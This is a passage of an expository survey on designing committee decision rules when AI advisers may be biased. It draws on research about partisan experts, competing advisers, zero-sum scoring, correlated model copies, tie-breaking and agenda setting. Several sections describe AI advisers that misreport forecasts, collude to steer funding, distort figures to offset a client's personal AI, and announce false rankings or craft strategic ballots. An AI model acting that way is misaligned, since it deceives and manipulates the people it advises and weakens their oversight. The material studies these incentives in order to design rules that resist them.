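In Lahr and Winkelmann's numerical example, yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Of the honest experts, 80% end up assigning a probability of 0.35 or 0.65 to yes, 15% assign 0.2 or 0.8, and 5% assign 0.05 or 0.95. Partisans are evenly split between yes and no. Solving their equations gives the following values for reports in favour of yes, and the values for reports in favour of no mirror them.

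| Share of partisans | A report of 0.65 counts as | A report of 0.80 counts as | A report of 0.95 counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 25% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Even a 1% share of partisans has a noticeable effect because honest reports of 0.95 are rare. At that share, about one in six reports of 0.95 comes from a partisan and contains no information. A report of 0.95 carries as much weight as almost five reports of 0.65 when there are no partisans, but only about two when the share is 5%.

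Once partisans make up 20% of the experts in this example, all reports on the same side count equally. No rule then does better than choosing yes if enough experts vote yes, which is qualified majority voting. The threshold depends on how likely each answer was beforehand and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Lahr and Winkelmann prove that voting is optimal in general when there are enough partisans on both sides, provided every expert has some evidence.

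The caps resemble Dworczak and Smolin's trust region, but here they arise from how partisans behave in equilibrium, not from the decision-maker preparing for the worst case. They mainly make specialists less useful. Evidence from a specialist who knows the answer for certain to a fifth of questions and nothing about the rest changes the decision-maker's belief, on average, as much as evidence from a generalist who is right 60% of the time on every question. Without partisans, a panel of such specialists is more useful than a panel of such generalists, because the decision-maker can follow whoever knows the answer. But partisans imitate that certainty, and when there are enough of them, specialisation no longer has any value.

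A committee that knew which advisers were partisans would lose only their evidence, and could still trust a confident report from anyone else. Learning who built and instructed each AI system may therefore help a committee more than adding another adviser. If the committee can't get this information, voting is a reasonable fallback, though the calculation assumes that the advisers' evidence is independent.

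### When every adviser leans the same way

A committee may instead know that all its advisers lean in the same direction. Kattwinkel and Winter (2026), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, ask which rule is best when several people with independent evidence are all more eager to say yes than the person who designs the rule. They allow any mechanism, including long sequences of questions, and prove that the designer can do no better than counting votes. Under the best rule, the decision is yes only if the number of yes votes falls within a certain interval. If the designer is demanding enough, any optimal rule that responds to the votes must sometimes change the decision from yes to no when the number of yes votes rises.

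Their illustration has nine voters, each with a piece of evidence that is right two-thirds of the time. Suppose the voters are advisers recommending whether a foundation should fund a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. The foundation wants to fund the project if it is more likely good than bad, which requires at least five of the nine pieces of evidence to be favourable. The advisers want to fund any project with more than a 6% chance of being good, which requires only three.

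If the foundation requires five recommendations, an adviser with unfavourable evidence will reason that its vote matters only when exactly four others are in favour. In that case, the project has a 1/3 chance of being good, which is easily high enough for the adviser to want it funded, so it falsely recommends funding.

| Rule | Do advisers vote honestly? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fund with five or more recommendations | No | 86% if they did |
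| Fund with three or more | Yes | 68% |
| Fund with four to eight | Yes | 79% |

Under the last rule, a false recommendation can still get a weak project funded by raising the count from three to four. But it can also raise the count from eight to nine and block a project that is almost certainly good. The adviser cares enough about that loss to vote honestly. The exact optimal rule also rejects projects with four recommendations about one time in twenty, which improves the result only slightly.

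Kattwinkel and Winter point out that ancient Jewish law had a similar rule. A court that unanimously found a defendant guilty in a capital case had to acquit.

The foundation would find this rule hard to keep, because it has to reject any project that all nine advisers recommend, even though such a project has a 99.8% chance of being good when the advisers are honest. If the advisers expect the foundation to give in, they no longer have a reason to be honest. The rule also depends on their evidence being independent. If the nine advisers were copies of one system that always agreed, the foundation would receive either no recommendations or nine, and it would never fund anything.

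## Competing advisers, copies and collusion

If every drug company supplied doctors with an AI adviser that favoured its own drugs, doctors could not trust any single adviser, but the biases might cancel out. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and proves that a user with several biased advisers can sometimes do about as well as with one that fully shares the user's goals. The user needs to know only how each adviser answers, whereas the foundation in Amorós's mechanisms had to know which adviser favoured which product.

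### When biases cancel out

The user chooses an action, and the benefit of each action depends on facts that the advisers know. Each adviser also gets some benefit from the user's choice. Each adviser's maker commits it to a fixed way of answering, as a developer does by releasing a model with fixed weights. The user questions all the advisers, then takes the action that looks best.

The main assumption is market alignment, which means that some weighted average of the advisers' benefits matches the user's own. Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for the user's benefit from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) for adviser *i*'s benefit. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

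|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

for every action and every possible state of the facts. The number *ε* limits the remaining mismatch.

The three vendors' advisers can meet this condition exactly. Suppose each adviser's benefit is the quality of the system the foundation buys, plus 0.3 if the adviser's own vendor sells it. The equally weighted average of the three benefits is then quality plus 0.1 for every system, so *ε* is zero. If C's vendor supplies no adviser, the best average is 0.15 higher for A and B than for C, relative to quality, and *ε* is 0.075.

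Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user's expected benefit, *V*, is at most 2*ε* below *V*\*, the benefit with a perfectly aligned adviser. The proof is short:

1. Any adviser could switch to answering as the aligned adviser would. The user could then ignore the others, and so would get at least *V*\*.
2. No adviser gains by switching, because otherwise this would not be an equilibrium.
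3. The user makes the same choices after the switch, whichever adviser switches. The weighted average of the advisers' benefits is therefore at least as high in equilibrium as after the switch.
4. That average is always within *ε* of the user's benefit minus *c*. So *V* − *c* + *ε* ≥ *V*\* − *c* − *ε*, which gives *V* ≥ *V*\* − 2*ε*.

The third step holds if an aligned adviser could tell the user enough to identify the best action. All the advisers in the model also have the same information. If only A's adviser knows about a security flaw in A, no rival can reveal it.

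A user who tests every adviser and then relies on the best one gets the same guarantee, even if no adviser could convey enough to identify the best action. The user would choose any adviser that switched to the aligned way of answering, so the outcome would again be the same whichever adviser switched. The guarantee holds only if the tests show how the chosen adviser will behave afterwards.

The advisers must also respond to one another. In an example from Collina and colleagues, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer about a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. Their benefits add up to the judge's, so market alignment holds, but each behaves as if the judge heard nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports every innocent defendant as innocent, along with half the guilty ones, the largest share at which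 the judge would still acquit. The judge reaches the right verdict two times out of three, no more often than by convicting everyone. An AI adviser designed for clients with no other adviser could behave the same way.

Collina and colleagues also prove a result for a user who sometimes picks a worse option by mistake and reports honest estimates in every round of conversation. With three options, their bound requires about 90 trillion rounds to reduce the error in the user's estimates to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 90% probability. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

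### When every adviser leans the same way

Suppose option A is always worth 0.5, while option B is worth 0.7 with probability 0.6 and 0.3 otherwise. Without advice, the user picks B and gets 0.54 on average. A fully informed user would get 0.62 on average.

Two advisers know B's value, and each gets the user's benefit plus 0.3 if the user picks B. If both stay silent, each expects 0.84. If one reveals the truth, the user sometimes picks A, and each adviser's expected benefit falls to 0.80, so silence is an equilibrium. Every weighted average of their benefits includes the whole bias, so *ε* is 0.15, and the theorem guarantees only that the user loses no more than 0.3. Ten more advisers with this bias wouldn't improve the guarantee. In another equilibrium, both advisers reveal everything because neither can hide anything alone, but the user can't count on that outcome.

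A third adviser that gains 0.3 when the user picks A would solve the problem. If the others are silent, revealing the truth raises its expected benefit from 0.54 to 0.74. The average of the opposing biases favours neither option, so the user gets 0.62 in every equilibrium. The opposing bias doesn't have to be equally strong, because the weights in the average can make up for the difference.

Market alignment could also arise by chance, if developers aim for the user's goals and miss in different directions. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many advisers would be enough. With three options and two possible states of the facts, about 1,100 advisers make *ε* at most 0.05 with 95% probability. The formula requires the developers' errors to be independent, but developers who use similar data and training methods are likely to make some of the same errors.

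### Experiments on market alignment

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios as an everyday person would, and treated these scores as the user's preferences. They created 100 advisers by rewording the instructions. The best weighted average of the advisers had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single adviser's. In a similar test that used people's average film ratings as the user's preferences, the error fell by 71%. A simple average did worse than the best single adviser on films, so the improvement depended on the weights. On opinion polls, weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers better than the best single model did.

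These tests give the theorem only loose support. The theorem requires a limit on the mismatch for every action and state, but the experiments measured average error, which can be small even if a few mismatches are large. The advisers in the first two tests were also a single model given different instructions, and they had nothing to gain from the user's choice.

Collina and colleagues also computed the equilibria of small games in which the user picks one of up to six advisers. The user's benefit never fell below the guaranteed level, though in some games it was no higher. Adding a second adviser usually helped considerably. An algorithm computed the advisers' best responses, so these results don't show whether language models or their makers would reach such an equilibrium.

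### A committee instead of one user

The theorem assumes one user with one set of preferences. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to many users who want different things, but each user chooses separately. A committee makes one choice for all its members, which can make the guarantee fail.

In the reform example, one of three members loses 3 and the other two gain 1 each. Suppose two advisers know who would lose. If the reform passes, the first adviser gains 1 and the second loses 3. Their average benefit is −1, which is also the members' total, so market alignment holds exactly for that total. An adviser aligned with the total would keep quiet, and the members would reject the reform. But the first adviser names the loser, and the other two members pass the reform. The second adviser can't undo the disclosure.

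The third step of the proof doesn't hold here. The reform fails if the first adviser switches to silence, but passes if only the second does. A single user can always ignore unhelpful information, but a committee member can't make the others ignore it. The theorem applies again if the members share all gains and losses equally, because they then want the same outcome.

### Scores that add up to zero

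Competition can also correct a scoring problem that rewards an adviser for steering a committee towards a predictable option. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson proposes giving each adviser its own score minus the average of the other advisers' scores, so that the adjusted scores add up to zero.

Suppose two advisers forecast *q*₁ and *q*₂ for the proposal that the foundation funds, and its true chance of success is *p*. Under the quadratic score, the first adviser's expected result is

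(*q*₂ − *p*)² − (*q*₁ − *p*)².

The term 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which made predictable proposals attractive under the quadratic score, is the same for both advisers and cancels out. In the example with A at 0.6 and B at 0.1, honest advisers now expect a score of zero whichever proposal wins.

The foundation can combine the forecasts with the mean-max rule, which averages the forecasts for each proposal and funds the one with the highest average. Suppose both advisers falsely report 0.05 for A and honestly report 0.1 for B. The foundation then funds B, and both advisers score zero. But either adviser could report 0.6 for A instead, which would raise A's average to 0.325 and get it funded. That adviser would expect to gain 0.55², or about 0.30, so the false agreement is not an equilibrium.

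Hudson proves that when a committee wants the highest expected value and has two advisers, the mean-max rule picks the truly best option in every equilibrium, and both advisers forecast that option honestly. Among scores that treat advisers, options and outcomes symmetrically, only zero-sum scores can achieve this. The advisers still have little reason to forecast the other options accurately, so the rest of the ranking may be unreliable.

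With three advisers, a false agreement can persist. Suppose A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with 0.55, and all three advisers report 0 for A and 0.55 for B. One adviser acting alone could raise A's average to at most 0.33 and lower B's only to 0.37, so B would still win. Two advisers could get A funded by reporting 0.6 for A and 0 for B, and each would expect to gain 0.18.

Hudson therefore uses strong equilibrium, in which no group of advisers can change its reports so that at least one member gains and none loses. Under this stricter definition, the mean-max result holds for any number of advisers. The committee can instead believe the highest forecast for each option, which Hudson calls the optimistic rule. Under this rule, one honest adviser is enough to get A funded, and ordinary equilibrium is sufficient. But committee members may find it hard to ignore every lower forecast.

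All these results assume that the advisers have the same information. When their information differs, an honest adviser can have a reason to start lying. Suppose both advisers know that A would succeed with probability 0.5, but only the first has studied B. The first gives B a probability of 0.1, and the second gives it 0.4. If both are honest, A wins and each adviser expects a score of zero. If the first instead reports 0 for A and 0.11 for B, the averages are 0.25 for A and 0.255 for B, so B wins. The first adviser then expects a score of about 0.09, because it has better information about B than its rival. Subtracting the rival's score therefore removes the reward for getting predictable proposals chosen, but can reward an adviser for promoting proposals that its rival is poorly informed about.

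Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. Training accounted for each forecast's effect on the decision. Networks trained on their own accuracy learned to steer the decision towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for the chosen actions improved, but their forecasts for all actions eventually got worse. With zero-sum training, both kinds of forecast improved, and the decision-maker got better results. Zero-sum training also reduced steering that a network had already learned. In one version, the network competed against a slightly different forecast of its own, which worked faster than removing the incentive to steer.

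### Three advisers or one adviser three times

So far we have assumed that the advisers are separate. Suppose three advisers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If the three advisers are copies that always give the same answer, the majority is right with probability 0.7. Copies don't help with market alignment either, because adding an adviser with the same aims as an existing one creates no new weighted averages of the advisers' aims.

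According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if independent advisers are each more likely to be right than wrong, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, examined how often a user would see such a panel split, with at least two advisers on each side. With 20 advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a split in about 61% of cases.

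If the advisers' accuracy is below 0.8, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. This takes 14 advisers at an accuracy of 0.7 and six at 0.6. For a large panel of *K* advisers with accuracy *p*, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (4*p*(1 − *p*))^(*K*/2), and the chance of near-unanimity like *p*^*K*. These rates are equal when *p* = 4(1 − *p*), or *p* = 0.8. This threshold has little direct use for a committee, because a panel can be both split and right. The size of the majority is more informative. Among 14 advisers with an accuracy of 0.7, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

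Too little disagreement can be a warning sign. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels whose errors were correlated through a shared hidden factor. The table gives their results for 14 advisers with an accuracy of 0.7, and the figures for exact copies.

| Relation between the advisers | Panel is split | All 14 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | About 1 in 20 million |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 82.5% | About 1 in 2,000 |
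| Correlation of 0.5 | 63% | About 1 in 66 |
| Exact copies | Never | 3 in 10 |

When 14 advisers agree, the committee can't tell from the answers alone whether they are independent, in which case they are almost certainly right, or copies, in which case they are right 70% of the time.

Correlated errors don't always make the majority less accurate. In one example from Sasahara and colleagues, all three advisers are right 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and none are right 20% of the time. The advisers are still right 70% of the time on average, but the majority is right 80% of the time. That is better than with independent errors, because a single adviser is never right when the other two are wrong.

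Evidence on real language models is less encouraging. Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit in which Kohli estimated that nine leading models acting as judges supplied only about two independent votes. If two independent advisers vote and a coin toss breaks ties, the result is no more accurate than one adviser's answer.

Running one system repeatedly has a similar weakness, even if each run is random. The system may be very reliable on some questions and close to guessing on others. Suppose its accuracy is 0.89 on half the questions and 0.51 on the rest, for an average of 0.7. The majority of 14 runs would then be right 76% of the time, compared with 94% if the accuracy were 0.7 on every question. On a question where the system is usually wrong, more runs make a wrong majority more likely.

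Copies also multiply an adviser's voting weight. Suppose four committee members each choose between two options by coin toss. An adviser with one ballot decides the result only when the members split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time. Three copies that each have a ballot and vote together decide it unless all four members agree, so they decide it 87.5% of the time. Copies can gain this influence without misreporting their rankings. In the opening Borda example, three ballots with the adviser's honest ranking would have elected A.

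A committee can prevent this by giving all copies of a system one shared ballot, but vendors may sell the same underlying model under different names. Testing the advisers on past questions with known answers can help identify such cases. Two independent advisers that are each right 70% of the time should both be wrong on about 9% of questions, while two copies are both wrong on 30%. Hard questions can also cause shared errors, so the committee should compare the advisers on questions of similar difficulty.

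### Advisers that coordinate

A zero-sum score can't penalize a false forecast that all the advisers share. If two advisers submit identical reports, both score zero, whether the reports are true or false. If both want B funded for some outside reason and again report 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, then B wins and both still score zero.

If each adviser cares only about its own total, it may still break the agreement. By reporting honestly about A, it gains about 0.30 in score but loses whatever B's success in the competition was worth to it. The foundation can multiply all the scores by ten, so that the agreement survives only if B is worth more than about 3.0 to each adviser. Multiplying the scores doesn't work against two advisers that act as one, because their combined score is always zero and even a tiny interest in B makes lying worthwhile. Strong equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because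 it lets advisers coordinate but assumes that they care only about their scores.

Copies of one system might coordinate without communicating, since the same input tends to lead them to the same report. Hudson's experiments used a network's own forecasts as its rival, but they didn't test collusion, because each training step held the rival forecast fixed and the networks had no outside goal.

With an honest third adviser, the other two lose some of their combined score if they collude to make B win. Under the mean-max rule, the colluding pair can each report 0 for A and slightly more than 0.25 for B, while the honest adviser reports 0.6 and 0.1. B wins, and the pair's combined score falls by only about 0.02. Under the optimistic rule, the honest forecast for A still counts in full, so one of the pair must report more than 0.6 for B, which lowers their combined score by at least 0.125. A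 committee that suspects collusion but trusts at least one adviser should therefore prefer the optimistic rule in a case like this.

Market alignment gives some protection against collusion. When *ε* is zero, any agreement that leaves the user worse off than with a perfectly aligned adviser also lowers the weighted average of the advisers' benefits, so at least one adviser must lose by it. This protection disappears if one company controls all the advisers, because it can give them the same aim.

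### An adviser that expects a second opinion

Committee members may also consult their own AI systems, and an official adviser that can predict those systems' answers has a reason to change its report. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser, either a human expert or a company's AI system, whose client might also consult a personal AI. The client takes a weighted average of an initial estimate, the adviser's figure and, if consulted, the personal AI's figure. The adviser can learn the personal AI's figure by asking the same public system, but doesn't know whether the client will consult it.

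Suppose the initial estimate has a weight of 1, the adviser's figure a weight of *e* and the personal AI's a weight of *a*, and the client consults the personal AI with probability *p*. If the client's initial estimate already equals the adviser's target, the adviser's best report differs from the target by

*pa*(1 + *e*)² / (*e*[(1 − *p*)(1 + *e* + *a*)² + *p*(1 + *e*)²])

times the gap between the target and the personal AI's figure. The adviser shifts its report in the opposite direction from the personal AI.

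For example, a client and an adviser both think a grant should be 50 thousand euros, while the personal AI recommends 40. All three figures have equal weight in the client's decision, and the adviser's loss is the squared distance between that decision and 50.

| Chance that the client asks the personal AI | Adviser's report | Decision without the personal AI | Decision with it | Adviser's expected loss |
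|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | – | 0 |
| 60% | 54 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| 90% | 58 | 54 | 49.3 | 2 |
| 100% | 60 | – | 50 | 0 |

The adviser's report becomes less honest as more clients use a personal AI, but the adviser's loss is greatest when 60% of them do. When only some clients use one, the adviser must choose a single figure without knowing how the client will use that figure. Liu and Sinchaisri show that the loss also rises with the weight the client gives to the personal AI, while the distortion is greatest when that weight is moderate. If the client trusts the AI very strongly, the adviser can't offset its answer, and distorting the report would only make the decision worse when the client doesn't consult the AI.

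If 50 is the right amount, this adviser wants the same result as its client and still submits a false report. Even when no personal AI is involved, an adviser might exaggerate to offset a client's mistaken initial estimate. In the model, clients accept the adviser's figure as accurate. A client who knew about the distortion would correct for it, and the adviser would then have to adjust again, as in the cheap-talk models.

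An adviser that can't change its figures might instead try to increase the client's trust in it, for example by obtaining a certificate. If it always reports 50 in the example, raising its weight from 1 to 2 reduces its expected loss by 4.9 when the client always consults the personal AI, but has no effect on that loss when the client never does. The pattern can reverse if the client starts with a mistaken estimate that the personal AI helps to correct.

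A committee could remove the uncertainty by agreeing that every member will consult the personal AI. The decision in the example would then be right, but the adviser's report of 60 would mislead anyone who later read it on its own. It may be better to show the adviser the other system's answer and ask it to explain any disagreement, so members can examine the reasons instead of averaging the figures.

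## Ties, voting order and shortlists

Who breaks a tie, which pair of options a committee votes on first, and who draws up the shortlist can each determine whether an adviser gains from misreporting its ranking. Committees tend to think less carefully about these rules than about how they count votes.

Suppose four members and an adviser use the Borda count to choose one of three proposals, so each ballot gives 2, 1 and 0 points. Three members rank the proposals B, A, C, and one ranks them A, B, C. The adviser's true ranking is also A, B, C. If it reports that ranking, B wins by 8 points to 7. If it reports A, C, B, B loses a point and ties with A on 7.

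Suppose the adviser values A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0. An honest report is worth 0.5 to it. If A wins the tie with probability *p*, the misreport is worth *p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), a gain of 0.5*p* over the honest report.

| How the panel breaks the tie | Chance that A wins | Adviser's expected gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | 1 | 0.5 |
| The adviser decides | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 0.25 |
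| Ballot of a randomly drawn member | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| B has priority | 0 | 0 |

As in the earlier Borda example, the lie can backfire if the adviser has guessed the members' rankings wrongly. The tie-breaking rule affects how confident the adviser should be before lying. Two members might actually rank the proposals B, C, A and the other two C, B, A, in which case the lie would elect C instead of B. With alphabetical tie-breaking, the adviser should then lie only if it is more than 50% confident that the members' rankings are those in the table. The threshold rises to 67% with a coin toss and 80% with a random member's ballot.

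### Fixed orders and random draws

Giving B priority in ties removes the adviser's incentive to lie to the panel in the table but creates one with other panels. Suppose the members rank the proposals B, C, A; B, A, C; A, B, C; and A, B, C. An honest report produces a 7 to 7 tie between A and B, while reporting A, C, B instead makes A win by 7 to 6. Under alphabetical order the adviser has no reason to lie, since A wins the tie anyway. If B has priority, the lie gains 0.5, and with a coin toss it gains 0.25. An adviser that assigned equal probability to this panel and the one in the table would therefore expect to gain 0.25 from lying under any of these three rules.

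*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that vote, breaks every tie by one fixed priority order. A misreport that helps the voter under that order may not help under another.

A fixed tie-breaking order can also keep a bad agreement in place. Bailey and Tovey (2024), in *Impact of Tie-Breaking on the Manipulability of Elections*, give a construction whose smallest case has five voters. The vote is by plurality, and B loses every tie. Three voters rank the options A, B, C, and two rank them C, A, B. If the three all vote for B, it wins by three votes to two, although it is nobody's first choice. None of the three can safely return to A alone, because B and C would then tie on two votes and C, their last choice, would win. Breaking the tie by coin toss wouldn't help, since C would still win half the time. If ties went to B first, then A, then C,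 one of the three could return to A without changing the result, and a second could then get A elected by doing the same.

Bailey and Tovey compare breaking ties by a fixed order with breaking them at random. They measure how little support the winner can have when voters lie only if it benefits them. They conclude that neither method is better for every voting rule, although they give different answers in their abstract and introduction about which one suits plurality.

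A random tie-break can draw one of the tied options, or it can draw one of the submitted ballots and elect the tied option that ballot ranks highest. *Ties Matter* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013) compares the two. Debian and Wikimedia use a voting method that breaks ties by drawing a ballot. One argument for drawing a ballot is that it discourages lying, because the draw may pick the liar's own false ballot. It doesn't discourage the lie in the table, which misplaces only B and C while the tie is between A and B. Including the adviser's ballot in the draw raises A's chance from 1/4 to 2/5.

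Drawing a ballot has another advantage when applicants can submit near-copies of a proposal. If A and a copy of A tie with B, a draw among the three gives A's applicant a two-in-three chance of winning, whereas with a drawn ballot the chance depends only on how many people prefer that applicant's work to B. But like random dictatorship, drawing a ballot excludes compromises. If half the voters rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, all three options tie under Borda, but no ballot would pick B.

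All this matters only when the vote is close. In simulations of Borda elections by Aziz and colleagues, the tie-breaking rule was needed in 2% to 4% of cases. In one set, a single manipulator succeeded 35.6% of the time when ties were broken in its favor and 33.3% of the time when they were broken at random. Many of those elections had dozens of voters, and small panels tie more often. If five people each vote at random for one of three options, plurality ends in a tie 37% of the time. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) notes that a single voter has no reason to manipulate an election that isn't tied, but under Borda one voter can overturn a small lead, as the 8 to 7 result shows.

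### Obvious manipulation

Random tie-breaking secures one formal guarantee. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (Aziz and Lam, 2021) applies a standard from Troyan and Morrill that is much weaker than strategyproofness. An adviser that knows the voting rule but nothing about the other ballots can still work out the best and worst results that could follow from each report it might make. A profitable misreport is obvious if its best possible result is better than the best from honest reporting, or if its worst possible result is better than the worst from honest reporting. A rule is obviously manipulable if it allows such a misreport.

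Aziz and Lam prove that no positional scoring rule is obviously manipulable if a random draw settles ties and gives every tied option some chance of winning. To see what the draw adds, suppose a foundation instead settles ties in favour of the oldest application. Four committee members and an adviser each strike out one of seven proposals, and the proposal with the fewest strikes wins. Five strikes always leave at least two proposals untouched, so every decision is a tie. The adviser's true ranking runs from A (best) to G (worst), F is the oldest application, and G is the newest.

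If the adviser honestly strikes out G, the worst possible result is F, which wins whenever nobody else strikes it out. If the adviser strikes out F instead, the worst possible result is E, because G still can't win when there is always an older proposal that also has no strikes. The adviser can work this out without knowing anything about the members. If the foundation drew the winner at random, striking out F would expose the adviser to G, its last choice, and the benefit of misreporting would no longer be obvious.

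If each voter can strike *s* of the *m* options, this kind of rule is obviously manipulable under a fixed order exactly when the number of voters is at most (*m* − 2)/*s*. The danger is greatest when a small panel considers many options and each voter can strike only a few. In simulations with three voters, 30 options and four strikes each, the voter had an obvious misreport for 95% of rankings.

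The theorem doesn't help a foundation that uses Borda or plurality, because neither rule is obviously manipulable even with a fixed order. Under Borda, the honest report A, B, C and the false report A, C, B have the same best possible outcome, A, and the same worst possible outcome, C.

Ordinary manipulation remains possible because the standard considers only the best and worst cases. It suits a voter who can't see the other ballots, but an adviser that has read years of minutes may predict them well. With a coin toss, the rule in the opening example meets the standard, yet the adviser's expected gain from lying is still 0.25. Plurality also meets the standard, though Aziz and Lam note that people generally consider it one of the easiest rules to manipulate.

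### How hard it is to find the right misreport

A profitable misreport is easy to compute under most simple voting rules, though computer scientists have hoped that the difficulty of computing one might protect some rules from manipulation. Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon (2011), in an earlier paper also called *Ties Matter*, describe Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's method. The manipulator puts its favourite first, then fills each lower place with any option whose total would not overtake the favourite's.

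In the opening example, the adviser puts A first, which gives A 7 points. Putting B second would give B 8, so the adviser puts C second instead, which gives C only 1. B goes last and finishes with 7 points, level with A, so A wins if the tie-breaking rule favours it. Obraztsova and colleagues show that the method works with any fixed tie-breaking order.

They also found an efficient method for every scoring rule when a random draw settles ties. This requires the value the adviser places on each option as well as its ranking. If a misreport would turn a sure win for B into a tie between A and C, the adviser benefits only if it values B at less than the average of its values for A and C.

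Breaking ties by drawing a ballot makes the calculation harder. A's chance of winning then depends on how many ballots rank A above all the other tied options, so the adviser must choose the best combination of options to bring into the tie. Aziz and colleagues proved that this makes the problem NP-complete for Borda, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the number of options. The problem stays easy for plurality. Obraztsova and colleagues showed that specially designed tie-breaking rules can also make Borda hard to manipulate.

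These results concern what happens as the number of options grows, so they offer a committee little protection. Four options allow only 24 rankings, and an adviser can try them all. Ten options allow about 3.6 million, which a computer can still check quickly. Aziz and colleagues ran brute-force searches on elections with up to 128 options and found the best ballot within an hour in all but seven of about 420,000 cases. In about 99% of cases with a tie, the best ballot when the winner was drawn at random from the tied options was also the best when a randomly drawn ballot broke the tie. An adviser could therefore usually do the easier calculation, which assumes a draw among the options, and get the right answer.

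### When the adviser breaks ties

Committees often let one person settle ties. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?*, Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh (2013) report that US vice presidents had cast 244 tie-breaking votes in the Senate, and that many elections leave the tie-breaking rule vague, so the chair can choose whichever rule suits them. A chair who only chooses among the final winners can simply pick the one they prefer. Under some rules with several rounds, working out how to break successive ties can be NP-hard, but this is no obstacle with only four options.

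It seems that an adviser should always want this power, but having it can get the adviser its worst result. Suppose the adviser votes alongside two members under plurality and also breaks ties. The adviser ranks the options A, B, C, one member ranks them B, C, A, and the other ranks them C, A, B. If everyone votes honestly, there is a three-way tie and A wins. If everyone knows the others' rankings and votes strategically, the reasoning goes as follows:

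- The adviser votes for A. If the members disagree with each other, A then wins, and if they agree, the adviser's vote changes nothing.
- The members can therefore stop A only by voting for the same alternative.
- The member who ranks the options C, A, B will not help elect B, its last choice, so it votes for C.
- The member who ranks them B, C, A can vote for B and get A, or vote for C and get C. It prefers C.

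C wins by two votes to one, and the adviser gets its last choice. The adviser would do better without the power to break ties. *PDL as a Multi-Agent Strategy Logic* (2013) finds that, in the same game, honest voting is an equilibrium if the three-way tie stands and each participant values it as much as its second choice. At the values used earlier, a random draw among the three options would be worth 0.5 to the adviser, compared with 0 for C.

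Robin Farquharson noticed the chair's paradox in 1969. *Chairman Paradoxes Under Approval Voting* (Brams, Felsenthal and Maoz, 1988) describes it as a case in which a chair with both an ordinary vote and a tie-breaking vote does worse than with the ordinary vote alone. Their earlier paper, *New Chairman Paradoxes* (1986), argued that controlling more votes does not necessarily bring more power.

The paradox holds on average across all possible strict rankings of three options, according to Braham and Steffen (2007) in *The Chairman's Paradox Revisited*. If everyone on a three-member committee votes strategically and nobody is indifferent between any two options, the chair gets what it wants less often than the other members. Braham and Steffen show that if the rankings may include indifference, the chair becomes the most successful member on average.

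The members must also know the adviser's ranking, which gives the adviser a reason to hide it. Suppose the members think each option is equally likely to be the adviser's favourite. If both vote honestly, the adviser can get its favourite, so to the members each option has a 1/3 chance of winning. The member who ranks them B, C, A could guarantee C by voting for it. But if that member values C less than the average of A and B, an equal chance of each option is better than a guaranteed C, so the member votes honestly and the adviser gets A.

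A false announcement can work even better. Suppose the adviser announces the ranking B, A, C, and the members believe it and expect the adviser to vote for B. The member who favours B votes for B too. The other member can't prevent B from winning, so votes honestly for C. The adviser then votes for A, which creates a three-way tie, and breaks the tie in favour of A. If the adviser has to vote in line with its announcement, B wins, which the adviser still prefers to C. Brams and Zagare wrote a 1977 article on deception in simple voting games.

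An AI adviser that circulates its ranking before the vote is in this position. Publishing the ranking helps members respond to it but also gives the adviser a reason to publish a false one. Taking away the adviser's power to break ties removes that reason, at least in this example, without requiring members to guess what the adviser really prefers.

### The order of votes

An adviser with no vote can still influence the result if its ranking sets the order in which members vote on pairs of options. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, study a committee chair who chooses which pair to put to a vote next until every option is ranked. The committee never votes on a pair that earlier votes have settled, so if A has beaten B and B has beaten C, A ranks above C even if a majority would prefer C to A.

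The chair doesn't know how members will vote, but it can use a strategy called insertion sort:

1. It begins with a vote between its two least favourite options.
2. It takes the next option up in its own ranking and puts it against the current leader.
3. If the new option wins, it goes to the top. If it loses, it faces the option in second place, then the one in third place, until it wins or reaches the bottom.
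4. The chair repeats this with each better option and finishes with its favourite.

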